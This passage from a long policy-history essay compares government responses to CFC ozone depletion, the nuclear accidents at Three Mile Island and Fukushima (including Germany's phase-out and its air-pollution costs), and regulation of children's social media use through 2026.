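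Momentum for regulation then faded. In 1980 the EPA announced that it might limit the remaining uses of CFCs. CFC makers and users formed a lobby to oppose this, and under President Reagan the agency let the plan lapse. The European Community capped its production capacity, but its factories had enough spare capacity that output could still grow. Many Americans believed that the aerosol ban had solved the problem, much as residents of Minamata had trusted Chisso's treatment plant. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents had offset much of the fall in aerosol use.

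### What governments agreed before they knew the cause

In March 1985 some twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which the World Meteorological Organization (2025) credits with recognising ozone depletion as a global problem. The convention required countries to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Negotiators had disagreed about cuts because each side wanted the world to adopt the measures it had already taken. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity.

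Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. Satellite records confirmed the loss. In NASA's figures, the lowest reading of the year over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual thinning, worst at about 40 km, but the hole had opened suddenly and much lower down. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in the winds or nitrogen compounds that an active sun had produced.

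Scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole when countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That month, measurements from a NASA research aircraft flying into the hole from Chile showed that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, but the team announced this only after the treaty was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had relied on models of slow global ozone loss, not on the hole.

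He is probably right about the formal argument. The timing still suggests that the discovery of the hole helped, since a decade of talk had produced no international limits and the treaty came 28 months after the discovery. But other things changed in those months too. World CFC production was growing again, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had taken the EPA to court over lead, had sued it over CFCs. American companies feared strict rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape, and in 1986 their lobby endorsed an international limit.

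The 1987 treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs and required a 50% cut by about 1999. These limits would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept accumulating. The decision to end production came after new evidence of ozone loss. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs, in a reply to three senators who had reminded him of the company's promise. On 15 March, an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

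So a prediction was enough to get a half-measure, and it took observed losses and an established cause to get a phase-out.

### How the treaty works

Each member limits its production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. The limits tighten on fixed dates. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply.

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have attracted CFC factories and sold to everyone else. To prevent this, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose both customers and supplies.

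A panel of scientists reviews the evidence at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

China and India stayed out despite the trade measures and joined only after the London meeting set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The fund is now shrinking. Members gave it a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol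 Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

Enforcement depends heavily on countries' own reports. In 2018, air measurements showed scientists that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A similar gap between reported and measured emissions remains for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. At the 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on new monitoring stations or on tools against illegal trade.

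### Whether the ozone layer is recovering

Every country has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the CFCs already in the air take decades to break down. Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

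In the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, reports in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) that scientists have finished the executive summary of the next assessment and that the full report is due at the end of 2026.

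More recent estimates put the Antarctic recovery somewhat later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. One reason for the delay is that the treaty still allows chemical plants to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace a delay in the recovery to these emissions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. The emissions and space debris could together delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

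As with steamboat explosions, a single year is weak evidence of a trend. The 2025 hole was among the least severe in over two decades, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

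### Why governments acted

A common explanation for the response to CFCs is that few companies made them. This made the treaty easier to negotiate and police once those companies were willing to accept it. But it does not explain why they became willing, since tetraethyl lead also had only a handful of producers, and a single factory poisoned Minamata.

The availability of substitutes explains more. Cheap hydrocarbon gases could replace CFCs in spray cans, but refrigeration needed new chemicals that still had to be developed. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it in 1986. To some extent, the prospect of regulation produced the substitutes that made regulation affordable. DuPont also stood to gain from the switch, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and replacements would sell for more. But profit was probably not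 the whole reason, because in March 1988 the company refused the senators and then reversed itself within three weeks.

Ozone loss was a remote chemical problem, but people feared the skin cancer it could cause, and those at greatest risk were pale-skinned citizens of the rich countries that made most of the CFCs. In 1987 Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, reportedly favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty. He was widely ridiculed, but he was making a serious argument about cost, and his colleagues responded to it as one. The president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the benefit of preventing skin-cancer deaths would far exceed the cost of controls.

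In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an EPA estimate that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, at a cost of about $21 billion. Most of the benefit is lives saved far in the future, so the total depends on how one values people not yet born. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the treaty would have been worth joining. By the same figures, the country would have gained even by acting alone, which removed the usual worry that others would not do their share. This is probably the best single explanation for American support, and it is hard to see how there would have been a treaty without that support.

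### Why climate treaties have done less

Diplomats copied much of this design for climate change. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets. Global carbon dioxide emissions have grown through most of this period.

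The most important condition missing for climate change was a cheap substitute. CFCs were a small part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 1997, and solar power was still very expensive. Millions of firms and billions of people burn these fuels, and some governments depend on selling them. Unlike with CFCs, the estimated costs of an agreement to the United States also exceeded the benefits. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. That estimate probably understates the damage from climate change, but it reflects fairly well how Washington saw the agreement.

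Kyoto also had no trade measures against countries outside the treaty, partly because of the same condition. Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse to buy CFCs from non-members, but fossil fuels go into making nearly everything, so an equivalent rule under Kyoto would have disrupted most of world trade.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a partial test. They replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which requires an 80% cut by 2047. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments can evidently agree to cut a greenhouse gas when chemical companies make it and can sell a substitute. But the treaty already had a fund, trade rules and thirty years of trust when governments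 added HFCs, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the progress came from the treaty's design and how much from the problem being easier.

### The five dates

| Date | CFCs and the ozone layer |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 28 June 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper |
| First official dismissal or clearance | About 1981, the EPA lets its plan for further limits lapse; earlier official reviews had supported the warning |
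| Public trigger | Autumn 1974, newspapers report the prediction; the discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985 was a second trigger |
| First binding rule | 16 September 1987, the Montreal Protocol (in force from 1 January 1989) |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | The Protocol as governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 |

The warning lag is a little over thirteen years. The trigger lag is about thirteen years if counted from the first news reports, or two years and four months if counted from the ozone hole. The American aerosol ban of March 1978 came less than four years after the warning, but it covered one kind of product in one country, and CFCs released anywhere in the world damaged the ozone layer.

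## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The reaction to nuclear accidents may have done more harm than the accidents, whereas the treaty on CFCs was worth its cost even on pessimistic assumptions. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 exposed people nearby to very little radiation, and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years earlier. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany closed reactors that had injured nobody and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. The extra air pollution probably killed hundreds of people a year, perhaps more than a thousand. The stage model ends with reform, so it does not distinguish a reform that removes a harm from one that replaces it with a larger harm.

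### Three Mile Island and the response

A reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor failed. The reactor shut down automatically, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes what followed in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Instruments in the control room showed that the valve was closed, and none measured how much water covered the core. The operators relied on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. It seemed to be getting too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

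Two days later, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and some 140,000 people left the area. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone standing at the site boundary throughout would have received less than 100 millirem, about what the area's natural background gives in a year. In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, counts more than a dozen studies of local people's health and concludes that nobody was hurt. But the epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalysed cancer data in 1997 and argued that cases had risen downwind. This would require much higher doses than the official estimates.

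President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. According to its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, people at various levels of the NRC had already pointed out that the pressurizer could mislead operators, but the matter "fell between the cracks". In 1977 a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that this is typical, and that organisations knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima but did not act on them. At the NRC this was neglect more than denial in Cohen's sense, because the warning never reached anyone who had to decide.

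In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, its chapter on the regulator, the commission proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. Carter instead kept the five and gave their chairman more power. The NRC did change how it supervised plants. It required better operator training and control-room instruments, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and made owners rehearse their emergency plans with local authorities.

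The Kemeny Commission also said that complying with regulations did not guarantee safety, and that the industry must police its own standards. Industry leaders later told the NRC that they had seen the need for a body of their own in April and May 1979, months before the commission reported in October. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect member companies' plants. Each company had good reason to care about its competitors' safety, since another accident anywhere could have led the government to close everyone's reactors.

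The plants became more reliable. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, American reactors produced 58% of their maximum possible output in 1979 and 88% in 2003. Most of the improvement came after 1987. Output isn't a measure of safety, but operators have fewer emergencies to misread when a plant rarely breaks down.

### Orders fell before the accident

No American utility ordered a reactor between 1979 and 2003, but the Energy Information Administration's annual figures show that orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island.

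| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 88 | 0 |
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

Reactor orders fell from a peak of 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. Utilities made 53 of their 124 cancellations before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

The immediate reason was financial. In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects because their finances had worsened and they expected to sell less electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Montgomery and Quirk (1978) found in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a California Institute of Technology report, that the average cost of new plants also rose from $217 per kilowatt of capacity in 1972 to $560 in 1976. Earlier prices had been misleadingly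 low because General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices between 1963 and 1966 to get the market started, and absorbed the losses.

But political opposition was partly responsible for the costs. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase before 1970 to bottlenecks in construction and licensing, and most of the later increase to opponents who intervened in the licensing process and obtained environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. So the anti-nuclear movement may have helped stop American reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident, by raising costs through licensing.

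It is harder to say what would have happened without the accident. In January 1978, Montgomery and Quirk did not know whether the fall in orders was temporary or permanent. New safety requirements after 1979 delayed plants already under construction and made them more expensive, and utilities cancelled another 71 orders. High interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand would have led to some of those cancellations anyway. The decline began before the accident, but the accident probably made it deeper and more lasting. Utilities still finished many of the reactors they had ordered earlier, and the number in operation rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

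### Fukushima and Germany's exit

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan. The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out the generators that ran its cooling pumps. Three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but in 2018 the Japanese government attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. The evacuation was much deadlier. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and officials in Fukushima Prefecture have linked over 2,000 deaths to the upheaval, many of them among old people moved out of hospitals and care homes. Some evacuation was necessary, but these deaths suggest that more caution does not always reduce harm.

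Germany had been arguing about nuclear power for almost forty years before the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the utility never built it. The movement helped found the Green party in 1980. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine reached much of the country. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. In 2002 a law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, which implied that the last would close in about 2022.

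Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition weakened this law in October 2010, giving older reactors eight more years and newer ones fourteen. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension, and within a day her government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. About 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests over the following weeks. On 27 March Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a Green-led coalition. On 30 June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

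Little of this depended on new evidence about German reactors. In May the government's reactor safety advisers reported that German plants had better protection against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima. An ethics commission that Merkel had appointed still recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of nuclear power's remaining risk. That was a reasonable response, but the approaching state election and the protests gave her a reason to act within days.

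Kingdon's theory fits this case well. Parliament did not have to design a policy in 2011 because the opposition parties had already written one into the law of 2002. The reactors' owners resisted, but they also had something to gain. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) points out that the same four companies owned many fossil-fuel plants, whose profits rose when the reactors closed. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

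After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the German government kept the country's last three reactors running through the winter. They closed on 15 April 2023.

### What replaced the reactors

The economists Jarvis and colleagues estimated how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each power station's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and the plant's characteristics. They then ran the model for 2010–2017 with and without the closures, and treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would not have isolated this effect, because Germany was also adding a lot of wind and solar power while fuel prices changed.

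On data not used to train it, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% in their annual output. Hourly records for individual plants existed only from 2015, so the estimates for earlier years rely more on the model.

The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and most of the rest came from imports and gas. Carbon dioxide emissions from German power stations were 13% higher than they would have been. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12.2 billion a year:

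- $8.7 billion for more than 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, at $7.9 million per life
- $1.8 billion for climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide
- $1.6 billion for running more expensive power stations and importing electricity
- $0.2 billion for illness
- minus $0.2 billion for the accidents and nuclear waste that the closures avoided.

The estimate of deaths is the most uncertain part. The team multiplied each plant's extra emissions by other researchers' estimates of the damage those emissions do. As a check, they measured how pollution at nearby monitors rose and fell with a plant's output. This put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths a year. That is half the first estimate, though the team describe the two results as remarkably consistent. They had good reason to prefer the larger figure, because the check counted only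 people living within 20 km of a plant and left out sulphur dioxide.

The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), reported a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It used data up to 2019 (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Deaths from air pollution still accounted for most of the cost.

Higher estimates are less reliable. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year. More reactors had closed by then, but Germany had also sharply cut its coal use, so such a high average is surprising.

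Japan may have had a similar problem. It shut down all its reactors in the years after the accident, and electricity prices rose. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, which found that people used less electricity as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell's team concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

### Accidents, waste and the alternatives to coal

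Defenders of the German phase-out can reply that an average leaves out what people fear most, a very unlikely accident that could make a region uninhabitable. A cautious government might pay a good deal to rule that out. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the closures would break even only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident between 2011 and 2032. They assume that the closures brought the end of nuclear power forward by about ten years, and that such an accident would cost $750 billion, the top of a Japanese estimate.

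For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so if its reactors were as risky as the average, the chance of an accident there over those 21 years was at most about 1%. An accident in a densely populated country could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the radioactive material out to sea. But it would have to cost over thirty times as much to change the answer, or about ten times as much if the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year.

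Waste is a weaker reason to close reactors early than one might expect, because Germany needs a permanent store for its existing waste anyway, and early closure avoids only the additional waste. Estimates of the combined cost of waste and accidents range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed $30 per megawatt-hour, the benefit of the phase-out rose to only $2 billion a year.

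A better objection is that coal did not have to replace the reactors. The phase-out may have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power that it would not have built otherwise. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for an additional 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by the end of the decade, their estimate of the cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The true cost could be lower still if the phase-out also persuaded voters to support renewables for decades, an effect that a model of power stations cannot measure.

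But Germany could have built the same wind turbines and closed coal plants before nuclear ones. Its coal power output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017 while renewable capacity more than doubled. The phase-out therefore did harm mostly because coal plants kept running when renewables would otherwise have replaced them, so Germans saw no sudden increase in smoke.

The estimate of climate damage may also be too high. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power stations and heavy industry, so extra emissions in Germany may have forced cuts elsewhere. This uncertainty applies to $1.8 billion of the cost, but not to the deaths from local pollution.

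I think there is convincing evidence that Germany closed its plants in the wrong order. The evidence is weaker on how many people died as a result, and weaker still on whether a country should build new reactors, which costs far more than keeping old ones open.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported phasing out nuclear power. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can rarely connect a death from heart or lung disease to a particular power station. London's doctors had the same difficulty with smoke. By April 2023, after a year of high energy prices, 59% of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought it was wrong to close the last reactors.

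### Same accident, different decisions

Governments everywhere learned of Fukushima on the same day, so differences in their responses must come largely from conditions at home. Britain continued planning new reactors after a review it requested from its chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail nuclear power. The NRC ordered American plants to add backup equipment, and in February 2012 it approved two new reactors in Georgia. France kept its reactors, which produced about three-quarters of its electricity. Italy had closed its last reactors after Chernobyl, and in June 2011 its voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors but let the existing ones keep running.

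Japan tightened its rules and set up a new regulator, but it did not abolish nuclear power. Germany, some 9,000 km away, did.

Dependence on nuclear power only partly explains which countries kept it. It fits France, but Belgium got about half of its electricity from reactors and still reaffirmed a phase-out in 2011, while Britain got less than a fifth and kept building. Belgium and Germany were more alike in their politics than in their dependence on nuclear power. Both had proportional elections, Green parties that had served in government, and a phase-out law that those parties had helped to pass. In Britain, both of the largest parties supported new reactors, and the electoral system limited the Greens to one seat.

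A law of this kind can also fail, as one did in Sweden. After a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, the Swedish parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010. The United States never adopted such a policy, although the accident had happened there. But in 2010 ten of Sweden's twelve reactors were still running, and parliament voted to allow replacements. The distant deadline had let Swedish politicians respond to public fear and leave the difficult closures to their successors, whereas Merkel closed eight reactors at once.

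### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Many governments have since reconsidered. By 2022 South Korea had put its phase-out on hold because of worries about energy security, according to Deschenes. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. In August 2025 the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new reactors, and Italy's government has been preparing a law to bring nuclear power back.

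Japan's energy plan of February 2025 dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at another of its plants for the first time since the accident.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. The owner of Three Mile Island plans to restart the site's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and to sell the electricity to Microsoft.

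Taiwan and Germany have not reversed their phase-outs. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, most voters wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. By then the owners had been dismantling the reactors for years, which made the decision much harder to reverse.

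These governments mostly cited energy security, climate targets and growing demand for electricity. The evidence on deaths from coal was available well before Russia invaded Ukraine, but it changed few policies. This suggests that governments correct a harmful reaction when voters start to notice the harm, which may be long after researchers have measured it.

### The five dates

| Date | Three Mile Island (United States) | Fukushima (Japan) | Fukushima (Germany) |
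|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | October 1975, an NRC study identifies small leaks and human error as major risks | July 2002, a government panel warns of a large tsunami along the coast that includes Fukushima | April 1986, Chernobyl |
| First official dismissal or clearance | 1977–1979, the NRC lets internal warnings lapse | August 2002, the regulator accepts TEPCO's refusal to model such a tsunami | October 2010, parliament extends the reactors' lives |
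| Public trigger | 28 March 1979 | 11 March 2011 | 11 March 2011 |
| First binding rule | August 1980, the NRC's rule on emergency planning | July 2013, new safety standards | April 2002, the first phase-out law; parliament restored its deadline on 30 June 2011 |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | Uncertain: nobody measured any harm to health | Uncertain: most reactors were shut, and no comparable accident has followed | None: the closures removed a small risk of accidents and increased air pollution |

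The warning lag is nearly five years in the United States, eleven in Japan and sixteen in Germany. The trigger lag is about seventeen months in the United States and two years and four months in Japan. The American trigger lag would be under two months if measured to the NRC's orders of May 1979, but those covered only reactors of the same design as Three Mile Island's. Germany has no trigger lag in the usual sense because its first binding rule came nine years before Fukushima, but parliament restored the 2022 deadline less than four months after the accident.

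## Social media and children

Researchers disagree about whether social media has harmed most of the children who use it, but governments and courts have acted anyway. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts. In 2026 American juries found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the company agreed to pay a total of about $17 billion to nearly every US state. The stage model fits this order of events fairly well. But it is unclear whether the harm was as large as the public believed, and the sequence of denial, anger and reform would look the same if the public had overestimated it.

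### From immunity to Cambridge Analytica

American platforms developed under unusual legal protection. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress did not want to punish companies for moderating, so Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stopped courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A 1998 law required parents' consent before a service collected data from children under 13, so most platforms set a minimum age of 13 and took users' word for their age.

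For years few politicians wanted more than this. Protesters organised on Facebook and Twitter during the Arab uprisings of 2011, and many commentators saw the platforms as tools of democracy. That year the American Academy of Pediatrics warned about online bullying and "Facebook depression", though on thin evidence.

Public opinion turned against social media in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Its clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, although its methods probably changed few votes. Congress questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for two days, and the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019. Despite the public anger, Congress passed no general privacy law.

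A state court imposed the largest penalty eight years later. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law more than 43 million times, and in October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, or about $580 per violation. Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the misleading statements or was harmed by them, according to Daily Sabah's *Meta ordered to pay $25B over Facebook privacy deception*. Meta plans to appeal.

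### The Facebook Files and European law

Children became the main concern in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files. These articles drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October that Facebook put profit before children's safety.

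Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems. It also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. In Cohen's terms this was interpretive denial, but Meta had a point, because its researchers had asked teenagers what they believed Instagram did to them, which is weak evidence of its actual effects.

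Two large European laws followed, but governments had proposed both before Haugen came forward. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to minors. No platform may use profiling to target advertisements at children. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

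In Britain, pressure for a law grew after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father spoke to the BBC in January 2019, and ministers published their plans that April. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires platforms to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These duties took effect in July 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

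### Australia's ban

Australia's government went further and much faster. In May 2024 News Corp's Australian newspapers began campaigning to keep under-16s off social media. The premier of South Australia took up the idea after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The federal government introduced a bill in November 2024, and Parliament passed it in about a week. The law punishes platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, but does not punish children or parents. It took effect on 10 December 2025.

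The first official results were poor. Australia's online regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children just before the ban and again about three months later:

| Children under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Those figures appear in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Given's *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban* adds that the survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents. More than half of the children said the platforms had never asked them to confirm their age. The children's offline activities changed little or not at all, and more parents were unaware that their child used social media. Daily use of messaging services rose by 11.8%,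 according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*.

The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show exactly how much of the change the ban caused. Children use social media more as they grow older, so the ban may have had a slightly larger effect than the raw figures suggest. But a separate university study also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, as Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reported in June.

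Andrew Leigh, a government minister, defended the ban by comparing it with the minimum drinking age, which teenagers also break (Reuters' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*). The comparison is fair to the extent that age limits can reduce drinking without ending it. The eSafety Commissioner blamed the platforms' weak age checks for most of the shortfall. She is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Still, the survey tested for early changes, not long-term effects, and while most children remain on the platforms, researchers cannot use the ban to determine whether staying off improves their mental health.

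Other governments acted before these results were available. In January 2026 France's National Assembly voted to bar under-15s from social media, and in February Spain's prime minister announced a minimum age of 16. In March Indonesia began restricting under-16s on platforms it considered high-risk. Denmark and Malaysia had announced similar plans in late 2025.

### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

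American plaintiffs got past Section 230 by suing over the design of the platforms rather than what users had posted. In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley said she had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and had developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. They compared the apps to a "digital casino", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

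Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. It was enough for them to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, even if social media was not the main cause. Meta pointed to abuse at home and noted that no therapist had identified social media as the cause.

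On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and at fault for failing to warn users. It awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta had appealed by 10 July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

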